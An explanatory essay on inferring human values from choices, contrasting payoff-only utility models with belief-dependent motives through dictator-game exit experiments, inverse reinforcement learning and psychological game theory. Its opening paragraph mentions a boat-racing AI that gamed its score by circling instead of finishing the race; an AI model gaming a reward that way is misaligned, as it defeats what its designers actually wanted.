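# Inferring human values from choices shaped by appearances and expectations

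## How values are inferred from choices, and a choice that payoffs cannot explain

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings or demonstrations. It appeals mostly because the alternative, having engineers write down the goal themselves, can fail. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a boat-racing game whose artificial player never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but the score was a poor measure of that. A system that could infer people's aims by watching them would not depend on anyone getting the score right.

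Choices are good evidence of what people value because, unlike talk, they require giving something up. But they still need interpreting. Suppose a woman gives $5 to a collector at her door. She may want the charity to have the money, or she may not care about the charity and only want to avoid seeming stingy to the collector. Both motives leave the same record, $5 less for her and $5 more for the charity, but a system that served her well would send more collectors in the first case and fewer in the second. Which motive the system infers depends heavily on what its designers assumed people could care about before any data came in.

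### From choices to utilities

Economists have inferred what people want from what they choose since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on purchases because, unlike satisfaction, they can be observed. Under this principle, called revealed preference, a person who chooses option A when B is also available shows that she likes A at least as much as B. A long series of such choices gives a full ranking of her options, provided she doesn't contradict herself, for example by choosing A over B, B over C, and then C over A.

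A utility function is such a ranking written in numbers, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. Any consistent ranking of finitely many options can be written this way. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all changes nothing. Utility in this sense is neither happiness nor money. The money or other material result that a choice has for one person is called the payoff. Someone's utility may rise even when her own payoff falls, if a stranger's payoff rises.

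The values an analyst infers from a choice depend on how the analyst describes the options. "$5 for me and $5 for him" and "$5 for me, $5 for him, and he knows that I decided it" can describe the same event. If the chooser cares whether the other person knows, an analyst who uses the shorter description will find contradictions in her behaviour that aren't there. The principle of revealed preference doesn't determine which description is right.

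### Inverse reinforcement learning

Machine-learning researchers also infer values from choices, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. According to Mindermann and Armstrong, the earliest papers, by Ng and Russell in 2000 and by Abbeel and Ng in 2004, looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by the widest margin. That works if the person behaves optimally, but people don't. Most later work follows Ziebart and colleagues, who in 2008 replaced the margin with a probability. They assumed that a person is more likely to choose an option the more valuable it is to her, but that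 she sometimes chooses a worse one.

For a single choice from a menu, this softmax choice rule (some papers call it Boltzmann rationality) reads:

P(a | R) = exp(U_R(a) / T) / Σ_b exp(U_R(b) / T)

Here U_R(a) is the utility of option a to a person whose reward function is R, the sum runs over every option b on the menu, and T is the temperature, which sets how much error the rule allows. The person almost always takes the best option when T is close to zero and picks more or less at random when T is very large. For example, a person who cares only about her own money, with utility measured in dollars, chooses $9 over $10 about 2% of the time at a temperature of 25 cents and about 27% of the time at a temperature of a dollar.

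Bayes' rule then turns a forecast of behaviour into an inference about wants:

P(R | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | R) × … × P(aₙ | R)

The learner starts with some weight on every candidate reward function. It multiplies each weight by the probability that a person with that reward function would have done what this person did, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Reward functions that make the person's choices more probable gain weight relative to the others.

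Every term in the two formulas carries an assumption. The starting weights, P(R), express what the designers found plausible, but they also fix the list of candidate motives. A motive that isn't on the list has a weight of zero, and no amount of data can raise it. Statisticians call it misspecification when the true motive isn't on the list. The formula still returns whichever listed candidate fits least badly, and the rescaling can make that candidate look highly probable.

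Multiplying the probabilities assumes that one fixed reward function lies behind all the choices and that the errors in them are independent. A person who changes her mind halfway violates the first assumption. The sum in the softmax rule assumes that the learner has the menu as the chooser saw it, including the options she refused. U_R(a) assumes that the learner correctly models what each option leads to and which features of the result can matter to the chooser. The exponential with its temperature assumes that mistakes are random, and rarer the more reward they lose. Mindermann and Armstrong object to this last assumption in particular. People err in systematic ways, for instance through loss aversion or inconsistency over time, and a learner that models errors only as random noise will treat a recurring mistake as a preference.

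Their main result goes further. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions, biases included. Given a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. This is proved by a planner that outputs the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given. In a less artificial example, one person maximises her reward, while another has exactly the opposite reward and reliably does the worst thing by it. Both act identically. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, and neither does preferring simple explanations, since some of the absurd pairs of planner and reward function are among the simplest. So the assumption about how people choose has to come from outside the data. Softmax is one such assumption. A rule about what people's utility may depend on is another, and it gets much less attention.

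### Utility on payoffs alone

The usual way to model a choice that affects several people is to let the chooser's utility depend on what each of them ends up with. With two people, this gives a function U(x, y), where x is the chooser's payoff and y is the other person's. Such an outcome-only utility model can represent many kinds of preferences. The chooser may care only about x, or may be an altruist whose utility rises with y. The chooser may also want the total to be as large as possible, want the poorer party to do as well as possible, or dislike gaps between x and y, which is called inequity aversion.

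A model of the form U(x, y) leaves out what people think, including their second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another person believes or expects. A dinner guest who brings wine because she thinks her host expects it is acting on a second-order belief. If she learned that the host expected nothing, she might come empty-handed, even though the bottle, its price and the host's enjoyment of it would be the same as before. Under the model, the two evenings are the same situation, so she should make the same choice in both.

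Testing whether that omission matters requires a case where the beliefs change while the payoffs stay the same or, better, a case where people give up payoffs to change a belief.

### The exit experiment

The standard laboratory tool for studying generosity is the dictator game. One participant, the dictator, receives a sum of money and divides it as she likes with an anonymous receiver, who must accept the division. The receiver can't retaliate, the two don't swap roles and they don't play again, so the dictator has no strategic reason to give. Even so, *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) reports that dictators usually give an average of 20 to 30% of the sum, and that a majority often give something. Dana, Cain and Dawes suspected that many givers were only doing what they thought the receiver expected, even though their giving suggests that they care how the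 receiver fares. To test this, they designed a way for dictators to leave the game.

They ran their first study at Carnegie Mellon University with 80 students, 40 of them dictators. The students had come to fill in unrelated surveys for $10 and were still in their seats when the game began. Nobody had announced it, so a receiver would have no reason to suspect a game unless told about it. Each dictator read her own instructions and the receiver's, then wrote down how to divide $10 in whole dollars. She knew that the experimenters would then hand the receiver both sets of instructions, even if she gave nothing. He would learn exactly which divisions she could have chosen, but not who she was.

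The experimenters mentioned the exit option only after each dictator had divided the money. Before any instructions changed hands, they gave her another sheet offering her $9 in place of her division. If she accepted, the receiver got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. If she declined, her division stood. Leaving saved her no time, since the task ended then either way.

The divisions were ordinary, with a third of the dictators giving nothing, 30% giving half, and an average gift of $2.40. Then 11 of the 40 took the $9 and left. Two of the eleven had kept the whole $10, so they gave up a dollar and got only the receiver's ignorance in return. The other nine had allotted the receiver something and now took it back. The size of the gift was barely correlated with leaving (0.10, well within chance), as Dana and colleagues had predicted. Leaving can let someone who gives half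 out of unease keep more money, and it can also make someone who keeps everything feel better if they feel bad about being seen to do so.

The dictator's choice to leave the game with ($9, $0), meaning $9 for her and nothing for the receiver, is hard to explain with outcome-only models. Staying would have let her choose ($10, $0), which gives her $1 more, or ($9, $1), which gives the receiver $1 more at no loss to her.

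If U rises with the dictator's payoff, then U(10, 0) > U(9, 0).
If U rises with the receiver's payoff, then U(9, 1) > U(9, 0).

If the dictator cares about her own payoff, she should prefer ($10, $0) to the exit's ($9, $0), and if she cares about the receiver's, she should prefer ($9, $1). No mix of selfishness and kindness therefore explains why she would exit. Inequity aversion doesn't explain it either, because ($9, $1) narrows the gap between them without reducing her payoff. To explain the exit by payoffs alone, we would have to assume that she wants neither herself nor the receiver to have the tenth dollar, perhaps because she wants the experimenters to keep it.

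This argument doesn't directly fit what most of the participants did, because the dictators chose between the exit and the division they had already written down, not between the exit and the whole game. A dictator who had given $5 was choosing between ($9, $0) and ($5, $5), and a selfish person would take the $9. The contradiction appears only when the dictator's two choices are combined. By giving $5, she showed that she liked ($5, $5) at least as well as ($10, $0), and by leaving, she showed that she liked ($9, $0) at least as well as ($5, $5), so she must like $9 for herself at least as well as $10. This inference is valid if her utility stayed the same between the two choices, but not if she simply regretted her generosity. Only the dictators who had kept everything chose directly between $10 and $9, and across both studies 3 of those 18 took the $9.

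### The private game

Dana and colleagues worried about three other explanations in particular. A dictator might leave because the exit feels like an escape from responsibility for the receiver, whatever the receiver knows. She might like being unable to share the $9 because it leaves her no decision to agonise over. Or she might take the experimenter's offer of an exit as a hint to use it, a response psychologists call a demand effect.

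Their second study, run several months later and again at Carnegie Mellon, randomly assigned 45 dictators to one of two games. Twenty-one played the game as before. The other 24 played a private version, in which the receiver would never learn that someone had divided the money. Any gift would come with a note thanking the receiver for his time and describing the money as an additional payment. The session had included other paid tasks, and receivers took the money without question. After dividing the money, the dictators in the private game got the same offer of $9.

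Responsibility, tied hands and the experimenter's hint are equally present in the private and standard games. If they caused the exits, people should leave both games at about the same rate. The games differ only in that leaving the private game doesn't change what the receiver knows or expects, because he isn't told about the game either way.

| Game | Dictators | Exits | Exits among givers | Exits among those who kept all $10 |
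|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, study 1 | 40 | 11 (28%) | 9 of 27 | 2 of 13 |
| Standard, study 2 | 21 | 9 (43%) | 8 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| Standard, both studies | 61 | 20 (33%) | 17 of 43 | 3 of 18 |
| Private, study 2 | 24 | 1 (4%) | 0 of 13 | 1 of 11 |

Nine of 21 left the standard game and one of 24 left the private one. Dana and colleagues report a chi-square of 9.70 (p < 0.01). Fisher's exact test, which is safer with counts this low, gives a p of about 0.003. The printed paper has two errors. Its text gives 9 of 24 for the standard game, but the chi-square fits only 9 of 21. A cell of its table gives 16 of 43 for the givers who left, but the rows add up to 17.

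The private game also helps with the problem of regret. A dictator who has given $5 in private can regret it as easily as anyone, and would gain by taking $9 instead of the $5 she was going to keep. But none of the 13 private givers took the $9. A dictator who wants to save the experimenters a dollar would also have the same reason to take the $9 in private.

Comparing the standard and private games also shows that error under the softmax rule can't explain the difference in exit rates. Error could account for the exits in the first study, where 28% of dictators left. At a temperature of $1, as worked out above, a purely selfish person takes $9 over $10 about 27% of the time. But the two games offer identical payoffs, so an outcome-only model has to predict the same exit rate for both, whatever the utility function and temperature. With random assignment, the observed rates should differ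 only by chance, but they were 43% in the standard game and 4% in the private game.

This is fairly strong evidence that the exits depend on the receiver's beliefs, with two reservations. First, the demand effect is the rival explanation ruled out least securely. The exit offer has an obvious purpose in the standard game, which is to keep the receiver from finding out, but it has none in the private game, so participants trying to guess what the experimenters wanted might well guess differently in the two. Second, "the receiver's beliefs" covers more than one motive. A receiver who never hears of the game can neither be disappointed nor think badly of the dictator, so the private game removes both worries. Dana and colleagues favour the explanation based on expectations, and they sketch a utility function in which the dictator loses utility by departing from what she thinks the receiver expects.

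Comparing gifts gives weaker evidence than comparing exits. If dictators give because receivers expect it, they should give less when receivers expect nothing. The average gift did fall, from $2.67 in the standard game to $1.79 in the private one, but with so few people a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). More than half of the private dictators still gave something, and a quarter gave half. Dana and colleagues claim that a gift in the standard game can't show that the dictator cares about the receiver, though they don't deny that those who gave privately may care.

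### How well the finding holds up

The samples were small, with 61 dictators in the standard game and 24 in the private one. A 95% interval for the exit rate runs from roughly 22% to 45% in the standard game and from about 1% to 20% in the private one. The two rates clearly differ, but the estimate that a third of people leave the standard game is imprecise. All the participants came from a single American university, and some of those in the second study came from a business school's participant pool. That may matter more than usual, because the motive being tested depends on what people believe others expect. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they thought keeping all $10 was what one ought to do and what others expected. Dana and colleagues wonder whether economics teaching contributed to this view.

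The costly exit has replicated well in other groups' experiments. In *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006) first offered a free exit. Dictators could play with 10 euros or dollars, or take the same sum and leave the receiver uninformed. In Barcelona 72% left, and in Berkeley 50% did. The average amount shared fell from €1.87 without the exit to €0.58 with it in Barcelona, and from $2.00 to $1.21 in Berkeley. Leaving for free does not by itself contradict an outcome-only model, because a selfish person is indifferent between $10 outside the game and $10 inside it. The fall in sharing is more informative, because anyone who likes giving could have stayed and given.

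Another of their experiments comes closer to the two-line argument. In Pittsburgh, 94 dictators divided $10 before they heard of any exit, and then chose whether to play again or to pass and take $10. The experimenters then raised the sum in the game step by step while the reward for passing stayed at $10. Passing did not undo the first division, and in each later round the dictators chose whether to play before dividing anything. Someone who regretted her first gift could play again and keep everything, so regret gave her no reason to pass. When the game held $11, passing gave ($10, $0), which is worse than both ($11, $0) and ($10, $1), as in the original design. Even so, 26% passed when they would stay anonymous, and 42% passed when they would have to hand the receiver the result in person. In the second group, 10% still passed when the game held $16, giving up $6 to avoid playing. At $20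 everyone played. The same people made all of these decisions in a fixed order, so some may have kept passing out of habit. Still, this is much better evidence than the original three people who took $9 over $10.

A fixed price of a dollar also misses people who would pay less than that to leave. In *Is generosity involuntary?*, Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007) instead asked each dictator for her exit price, the smallest sum she would accept to leave. The average was 82% of the amount in the game. Only 36% of the subjects named a price consistent with selfish or outcome-based social preferences. The other 64% is about twice the share that left in the original study.

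The largest of these experiments, reported in *Gender differences in giving in the Dictator Game* (Klinowski, 2018), had over 600 students in Pittsburgh and Santiago. Each participant divided ten units of money and then chose the probability, from 10% to 90%, that a computer would quietly replace the division with nine units for the giver and none for the receiver. Anyone who cares only about payoffs should pick 10%, by the same dominance argument. In Pittsburgh 41% picked a higher probability, as did 65% in Santiago. Among those who had given at least two units, the figures were 79% and 81%, while among those who had given nothing they were 13% and 25%, so the choices were not random. This differs from the original result, where the size of the gift hardly mattered, and it leaves some room for regret as an explanation, since people who had given more were more likely to raise the chance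 of taking it back.

Klinowski looked for a difference between men and women, and his result shows how a record of gifts can mislead. Women gave about half a unit more than men on average, but they were also more likely to raise the odds of taking the gift back. Once he accounted for this, the expected transfers of men and women were statistically indistinguishable. An observer who saw only the first set of decisions would have concluded that the women cared more about the receivers' payoffs.

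The private game has had less follow-up, and the results are more mixed. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, ran a larger version online without an exit option, analyzing 383 dictators who each divided a dollar in five-cent steps. He varied what the receiver would find out. When the receiver would learn of the game only if the dictator gave nothing, the share giving nothing fell from 49% to 34%, and the share giving exactly five cents rose from 5% to 16%. Those dictators apparently paid the minimum to keep the receiver from finding out. They came up with the idea themselves, so a hint from the experimenter is unlikely to explain it. An outcome-only model can't explain the shift, since both versions offered the same divisions with the same payoffs.

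But complete privacy did not clearly reduce giving. Dictators whose receivers would learn nothing gave 13.5 cents on average, against 19.3 cents in the ordinary game, and the difference was not statistically significant. More surprisingly, the share who gave nothing did not clearly rise when Winking hid only those decisions. A reluctant giver could then keep the whole dollar without the receiver hearing of it, a better deal than the exit option, which costs money. Yet 57% gave nothing, against 49% in the ordinary game, a difference that could be due to chance. The low stakes and the wordy privacy rules may explain some of this. It may also be that many givers will take a way out if an experimenter points to it but won't look for one themselves.

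## The case for keeping utility on outcomes

Some dictators pay a dollar to leave the game, which is hard to explain if people care only about outcomes. There are two ways to keep utility on outcomes despite this. One is to keep U(x, y), because payoffs explain most of what people do when they share, and treat the exits as noise or an oddity of the laboratory. The other is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that $9 with a receiver who never hears of the game is a different outcome from $9 with a receiver who does.

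### Two numbers for fairness

The best-known payoff model of fairness is the one that Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, built to explain why people share in some experiments and behave selfishly in others. For two people it reads:

U(x, y) = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the chooser's payoff and y is the other person's. The number α measures how much she minds each dollar by which she is behind, and β how much she minds each dollar by which she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. So nobody enjoys being ahead, nobody would burn a dollar just to shrink her lead, and being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. (They admit that some people do enjoy being ahead, but argue that such people make little difference in the games they study.)

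Suppose a dictator has $10 to divide and her α is 1. Her utility then depends on β as follows, with the $9 exit in the last row:

| Dictator's and receiver's payoffs | Utility if β = 0.3 | Utility if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| $9, $1 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| $7, $3 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| $5, $5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $4, $6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $9, $0 (exit) | 6.3 | 3.6 |

She does best by keeping everything if β is 0.3 and by giving half if β is 0.6. Each dollar she gives costs her a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so if β is more than 0.5, she does better by giving until the shares are equal.

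The model appeals mostly because the same two numbers are supposed to work in other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. A responder with α = 0.5 who is offered $2 out of $10 gets 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 from accepting and 0 from refusing, so she refuses. Real responders often refuse low offers, even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income. A value learner could in principle estimate α and β from one kind of choice and use them to predict another, which Fehr and Schmidt propose as a test of the theory.

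They also acknowledge where the formula fails. It predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, but in one study they cite, about 60% gave something in between. To fix this, they let each further dollar of advantage over the other player hurt more than the last. They also leave out intentions, because modelling them requires much harder mathematics, and argue that α and β can stand in for intentions, since people judge intentions largely by how fair the result is. But they describe an experiment by Blount in which responders accepted lower offers from a random device than from a proposer who chose the offer. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so an α fitted to one would give wrong forecasts for the other.

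Leaving is still never the best choice when β is below 1, because it is worth 9(1 − β) while keeping everything is worth 10(1 − β).

### Consistent givers

People might give on impulse rather than according to a utility function, in which case fitting α and β to their gifts would be pointless. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested this by treating giving as a purchase. GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, is a condition that a set of choices meets exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

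They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide with an anonymous partner and varied what the tokens were worth. Each point was worth 10 cents. In one problem, a student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points if she kept it and 1 point if she passed it on. In another, the number of tokens was the same but the values were reversed. A student might pass 36 tokens in the first problem, leaving her with 12 points and her partner with 36, but only 4 in the second, leaving her with 36 and her partner with 12. In each problem, she could have achieved the division she chose in the other and had tokens left over. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce that pair of choices.

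Most of the students faced eight such problems and the rest faced eleven. Only 18 of the 176 ever violated the axioms, and only 3 did so seriously. The test was hard to pass by chance, since simulated students who chose at random violated the axioms 78% of the time on eight problems and 95% on eleven. The students also differed in intelligible ways. About 23% always maximised their own payoff, 14% always equalised the two payoffs, and 6% always gave the tokens to whoever got more points for them. The other 57% came close to one of these patterns. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the experiment, Eckel (2021) describes giving as responding to price and endowment much as consumer purchases do.

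This is good evidence that a payoff function can summarise how a person gives in a fixed setting, but weaker evidence that she cares about the payoffs themselves. A student who splits equally only because she thinks her partner expects it will pass the test perfectly, and an observer will record her as liking equality. Andreoni and Miller more or less allow for this, since they expect preferences over payoffs to shift with anonymity, framing and other features of the situation. They suggest that a fuller theory would have one well-behaved utility function for each setting.

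Letting the utility function vary by setting helps explain many anomalies, such as people giving less when nobody will know, but it doesn't explain why a dictator would choose $9 outside the game over $10 inside it. She compares the two options in the same setting, with the same weights, and no change in those weights makes her prefer $9. Someone could reply that her weights would change once she had left, but that treats $9 outside the game as a different outcome from $9 inside it, which already redescribes the outcomes.

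### A search through 526 utility functions

Fehr and Schmidt assumed the form of their utility function, whereas Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025, revised 2026) searched for one in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. Seventy-three students played online in groups of four to eight, taking turns to choose between two allocations and to predict another player's choice. A computer drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 games. The variety helps separate kindness from a dislike of inequality. An analyst can't separate them in an ordinary dictator game, because the total is fixed and every dollar given also narrows the gap between the players until the split is even.

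Stanley and colleagues built 526 candidate functions by switching 17 features on and off, and ranked them by a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The winner gives option A, when the alternative is B, the utility

U(A) = V₁(x_A − x_B)^γ₁ + V₂(y_A − y_B)^γ₂ − α · max(y_A − x_A, 0)^γ₃ − β · max(x_A − y_A, 0)^γ₃

V₁ and V₂ are the weights on one's own and the other player's payoff, and the three exponents let large differences count more or less than proportionally. On average, V₁ was 0.68, V₂ was 0.05, α was 0.02 and β was 0.26, so these students minded being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. Stanley and colleagues call β guilt, as Fehr and Schmidt's followers often do, but it involves no belief about what anyone expects. Fehr and Schmidt's function ranked 292nd out of 526, and the one Andreoni and Miller used ranked 255th.

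The headline figure, that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, is less certain than it sounds. It averages individual ratios for only 30 of the 73 students, after excluding those who put a negative weight on either payoff. A third of the choosers had put a negative weight on the other player's. For the same 30 people, their own payoff made up about 75% of the combined weight on average, a ratio of three to one. Dividing the average weights for all 73 gives more than fourteen to one. The students earned course credit rather than money, and they knew they might meet the same partner again, which Stanley and colleagues concede probably changed how they chose.

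For a value learner, though, the most attractive result may be a simulation that used the inference method described earlier, Bayes' rule with a softmax choice rule. Simulated observers watched 24 choices by artificial players who cared only about payoffs, and their estimates of the players' altruism correlated at 0.89 with the true values. If people care only about payoffs, a learner can find out a lot from a couple of dozen choices, using only amounts that anyone can record.

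Stanley and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for starting with payoffs. Any choice that affects two people involves what each of them gets, the gap between their payoffs and the size of the stakes. More players, more moves or a longer history add considerations but never remove these. Preferences over outcomes are therefore, in their words, what "every other motive ultimately operates on top of."

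This argument is partly right, because it's hard to say what makes an act kind, or what counts as disappointing someone, without mentioning what people end up with. Every social choice does involve payoffs, but that doesn't mean a simple game isolates people's preferences over them. The dictator game removes retaliation and bargaining, but the receiver can still form an opinion of the dictator. In this experiment, the partner saw each choice after predicting it. A student who passed up 5 points to avoid looking greedy would have raised the estimate of β or V₂, because the utility function has no separate term for that motive.

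Stanley and colleagues make the same complaint about older models. They point out that when a function lacks a term for some motive, the remaining terms absorb its effect, and the estimates can be stable but misleading. They were criticizing functions with no separate term for altruism, but the criticism also applies to their own search, in which all 526 candidates depend on payoffs alone. They report that the winner closes 95% of the gap between chance and the best achievable fit. But they calculate the best achievable fit by giving each student whichever of the 526 suits her best, so the figure can't reveal a motive that all 526 leave out. They don't deny that such motives exist, and they propose extending their method to guilt and image concerns in later work.

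The winning function, the best single payoff function in the search, is also awkward for a defender of U(x, y) because it is not strictly a function of the outcome. Its first two terms compare each payoff in A with the corresponding payoff in B, so how much a student values getting 4 points depends on whether the option she turned down would have given her 3 or 1. The evidence for this dependence is mixed, since a different function, which measures payoffs against a fixed midpoint, fits 37 of the 73 students better.

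### Is laboratory giving an artefact?

Someone who wants to keep utility on payoffs could go further and attribute the gifts, as well as the exits, to a demand effect. Asking a student on a form how much of her $10 she would like to give away plainly invites her to give some.

Dictator game experiments provide good evidence for part of this. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. In the ordinary version, 71% of dictators gave something. When they could also take up to $1 from the receiver, only 35% gave. When they could take all $5, 10% gave and about 40% took everything. In another version, where both players earned their money by stuffing envelopes, more than two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator Game Giving*, also found that an option to take could lead dictators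 to take instead of give. He thought the most likely explanation was that participants look to the design of the experiment for hints about how to behave.

But payoff models can't explain this result either. In List's game, a dictator who gives nothing ends with $10 and the receiver with $5. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator with β above 0.5 gives, and she never wants to take, because taking widens a gap she already dislikes. Adding the option to take may tempt dictators who were keeping everything, but the givers should go on giving. The same holds for any utility function of the usual convex shape, in which a mixture of two results is at least as good as the worse of them. Suppose she prefers ($9, $6) to ($10, $5). If she also preferred ($11, $4) to ($9, $6), then ($10, $5), which lies halfway between them, would have to be at least as good as ($9, $6), which contradicts her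 first preference. So, leaving random error aside, the share of givers should have stayed at about 71%.

Dismissing the exits as laboratory artefacts also weakens the defender's case. If laboratory gifts are poor evidence of what people value, then the estimates of α, β and V₂ must be discarded along with the exits, because they all come from the same kind of experiment. And people who adjust their behaviour to what a researcher seems to expect are responding to someone's expectations, which is one of the motives that U(x, y) leaves out. The objection would help the defender only if people did this only in laboratories, but tipping, gift-giving and dinner parties suggest that they do it elsewhere too.

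### Describing the outcome more fully

Bardsley considered another explanation, that the value of an option depends on which other options are available. Amartya Sen had already argued that this isn't irrational. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a dinner guest who can take the last apple or go without. She goes without out of politeness, but would take an apple if there were two. Her choices seem contradictory, because adding an apple she doesn't eat reverses her preference between having an apple and having nothing. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

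In another of his examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the invitation were to tea or cocaine. The added option doesn't change what drinking tea is like, but she learns something about her host from it. The two examples correspond to two ways of reading List's result. An option to take money may change what giving nothing amounts to, since it is no longer the meanest thing a dictator can do. Or the dictator may infer from the option what the experimenter regards as acceptable.

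Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) adds a case where the menu stays fixed and only the person choosing changes. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host steered her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't grab it herself. She would be sitting in the same chair either way, and only how she got there would differ.

The natural response is that the analyst has described these outcomes too briefly. Taking the last apple while the other guests watch is a different outcome from taking one of two apples. Once the analyst distinguishes them, the guest's preferences are consistent and can go into an ordinary utility function. The same approach works for the exit. Let z be 1 if the receiver learns of the game and 0 if he doesn't, and write utility as U(x, y, z). A dictator who leaves prefers ($9, $0, 0) to ($10, $0, 1), which is not contradictory.

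### What stops it from fitting anything

If an analyst may split an outcome in two whenever someone's choices conflict, any set of choices can be made consistent. No one could fail Andreoni and Miller's test, because a student who gave generously at a high price and stingily at a low one could be said to value "giving at a high price" for itself.

John Broome took up this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular unless staying home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying home after turning down the mountains. Broome's rule is that we should count two outcomes as different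 only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether Maurice can distinguish the two therefore depends on whether avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer something.

This restricts redescription, but it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about. Someone has to decide whether being watched is a good reason to leave an apple in the basket. An economist who wants to predict the guest's choice doesn't care whether her reason is good. The designers of a value learner might care, but if they build their judgement into the list of possible outcomes, the learner will never encounter evidence against it.

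A less philosophical restriction is to fix the extra features in advance and require them to predict new choices. The variable z does reasonably well by this standard. If dictators leave to keep the receiver from knowing, they shouldn't pay to leave a game he will never hear about, and in the private game almost nobody did. This prediction could have failed, whereas a variable that recorded only whether the dictator had used the exit would fit the original result equally well but predict nothing about the private game, where the exit was also available. The charge that redescription can fit anything therefore applies to a method that adds features after each surprise, but not to a list of features fixed in advance.

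### Outcomes that contain beliefs

If outcomes may include what people know, they could presumably also include what people believe and expect. Psychological games, in which utility depends on beliefs, would then be ordinary games with longer descriptions of the outcomes. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give reasons to think this approach would lose something.

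Matthew Rabin gives the example of a couple choosing separately between the opera and a boxing match. If both go to the boxing, she gets ½ and he gets 1. If both go to the opera, she gets 1 and he gets ½. If they go to different places, neither gets anything. Suppose he is going to the boxing. If she thinks he expects her there, she wants to join him. If she thinks he expects her to be at the opera, and is going to the boxing anyway to spoil her evening, she may want to go to the opera and spoil his. His action and her two possible results are the same in both cases, but her preference between those results reverses, so no list of utilities for who goes where can represent both preferences.

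We can add the man's expectation to the outcome, so that "she is at the opera and he expected her to be" counts as an outcome, but this changes the kind of game. In an ordinary game, the analyst writes down the utilities first and then works out what the players will do. Here the outcome includes his expectation about what she will do, which depends on her utilities, so part of the outcome isn't settled until the analyst has solved the game. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call such beliefs endogenous, which is why they use a different framework rather than a longer list of outcomes.

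How much this matters depends on the task. To predict what the couple will do, an analyst has to work out their actions and expectations together. But once she has made her choice and the analyst only has to interpret it, the expectations are facts about that evening, and it makes little difference whether they are classed as part of the outcome or as beliefs. The redescriber and the psychological game theorist then agree about what belongs in the utility function and disagree mainly about what to call it.

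### What the learner would have to record

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner assigns rewards to states, and a state contains only the facts the designers chose to record. If two situations have the same recorded facts, the learner must give them the same reward.

For Sen's dinner guest, the state must include the apples she left behind, and for the guest in the comfortable chair, it must include who put her there. Maurice sits in the same armchair at home whether he refused the mountains or Rome, so the state must record which option he turned down. It must also include what other people find out later. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that traditional game theory doesn't specify what players know once a game is over, because that can't affect the theory's predictions. In the exit experiment, what players knew afterwards was the only difference between the standard game and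 the private one, and most of the exits disappeared in the private game.

Naively adding the menu to the definition of an outcome makes learning hopeless. There are 11 ways to divide $10 in whole dollars, so if utility depends only on the division, the learner has 11 utilities to estimate. If it also depends on the menu, there are 11,264, because each division can appear on 1,024 different menus. Worse, a choice from one menu would then be no evidence about choices from any other. The learner can generalise only if its designers specify which features of a menu matter, such as whether an option is the least generous one available, and that is another assumption about motives made before collecting any data.

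Some of what the learner needs can't be recorded. A camera at the dinner table can count the apples and the guests, but it can't show whether the host minds who takes the last apple, or whether a guest thinks he does. The learner would have to infer what the guest believes about the host's expectations from the same behaviour it uses to infer what she wants.

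## The case for putting beliefs into the utility function

A dictator who pays a dollar to keep the receiver from hearing of the game apparently cares what the receiver believes. Psychological game theory treats this concern as a real preference by letting utility depend on beliefs as well as payoffs, so it can explain why dictators pay to exit. But the framework does not specify which motive is involved, and experiments on guilt, the emotion economists have studied most within it, have had mixed results.

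### What enters utility

Battigalli and Dufwenberg separate the rules of a game from the game itself. The rules cover who moves when, what each player can do and how much money each course of play leads to. They don't settle what anyone will do, because that depends on what the players want. In traditional game theory, the analyst adds their wants by giving each player a number for every way the game can end. In a psychological game, the number for an ending also depends on what the players believe:

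Traditional: u_i(z)
Psychological: u_i(z, α₁, …, αₙ)

Here z is the sequence of moves that the players actually made, and α_j describes how likely player j thought each possible sequence was.

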